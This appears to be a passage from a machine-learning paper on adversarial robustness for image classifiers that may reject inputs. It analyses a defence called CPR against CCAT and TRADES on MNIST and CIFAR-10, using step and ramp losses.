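The best choice is $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives a distance of $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$. If rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error, the classifier has to be robust at only half the budget, as in Tramèr's construction. If rejecting perturbations up to half the budget counts as an error, this rises to three quarters of the budget. The advantage of rejecting disappears as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

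Suppose every clean input is at least $0.75\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary, and the defender rejects inputs within $0.25\varepsilon$ of it. A perturbation of up to $0.5\varepsilon$ leaves the input outside the rejected band, with the right label. A larger perturbation, up to $\varepsilon$, may move the input into the band or across the boundary, but not past the band on the other side, so the defender never accepts a misclassified input.

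Their defence, CPR, estimates the distance to the boundary with a few steps of PGD and rejects the input if PGD finds a different label within a small radius. They set the radius so that CPR rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. They then tested it with adaptive attacks, some designed to make CPR accept misclassified inputs and others to make it reject barely changed images. The table gives the total robust loss, with L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

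| Defence | MNIST, step $\alpha_0=0$ | MNIST, step $\alpha_0=0.05$ | MNIST, ramp $t=2$ | CIFAR-10, step $\alpha_0=0$ | CIFAR-10, step $\alpha_0=0.05$ | CIFAR-10, ramp $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 16.8% | 92.6% | 94.5% | 72.3% | 100% | 98.4% |
| TRADES, rejecting low confidence | 6.0% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| TRADES with CPR | 4.2% | 4.2% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

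CCAT looks reasonable on MNIST when the loss penalizes only rejections of clean images, but its performance drops sharply when rejecting small perturbations is penalized too. CPR's results hardly change under the step loss. On MNIST, CPR does worse than the confidence threshold under the ramp loss, which also penalizes rejecting fairly large perturbations. For nearly every MNIST digit, the attacks found a perturbation within the full budget that made this version of CPR reject the image.

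The step loss is very lenient on CIFAR-10 because five per cent of 8/255 is 0.4 on the 0-to-255 scale, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. CPR still had the lowest loss under the ramp loss, which is stricter there. At twice the budget, however, its step loss with $\alpha_0 = 0$ rose to 78.1%, so rejecting inputs near the boundary helps only as far as the underlying classifier is robust.
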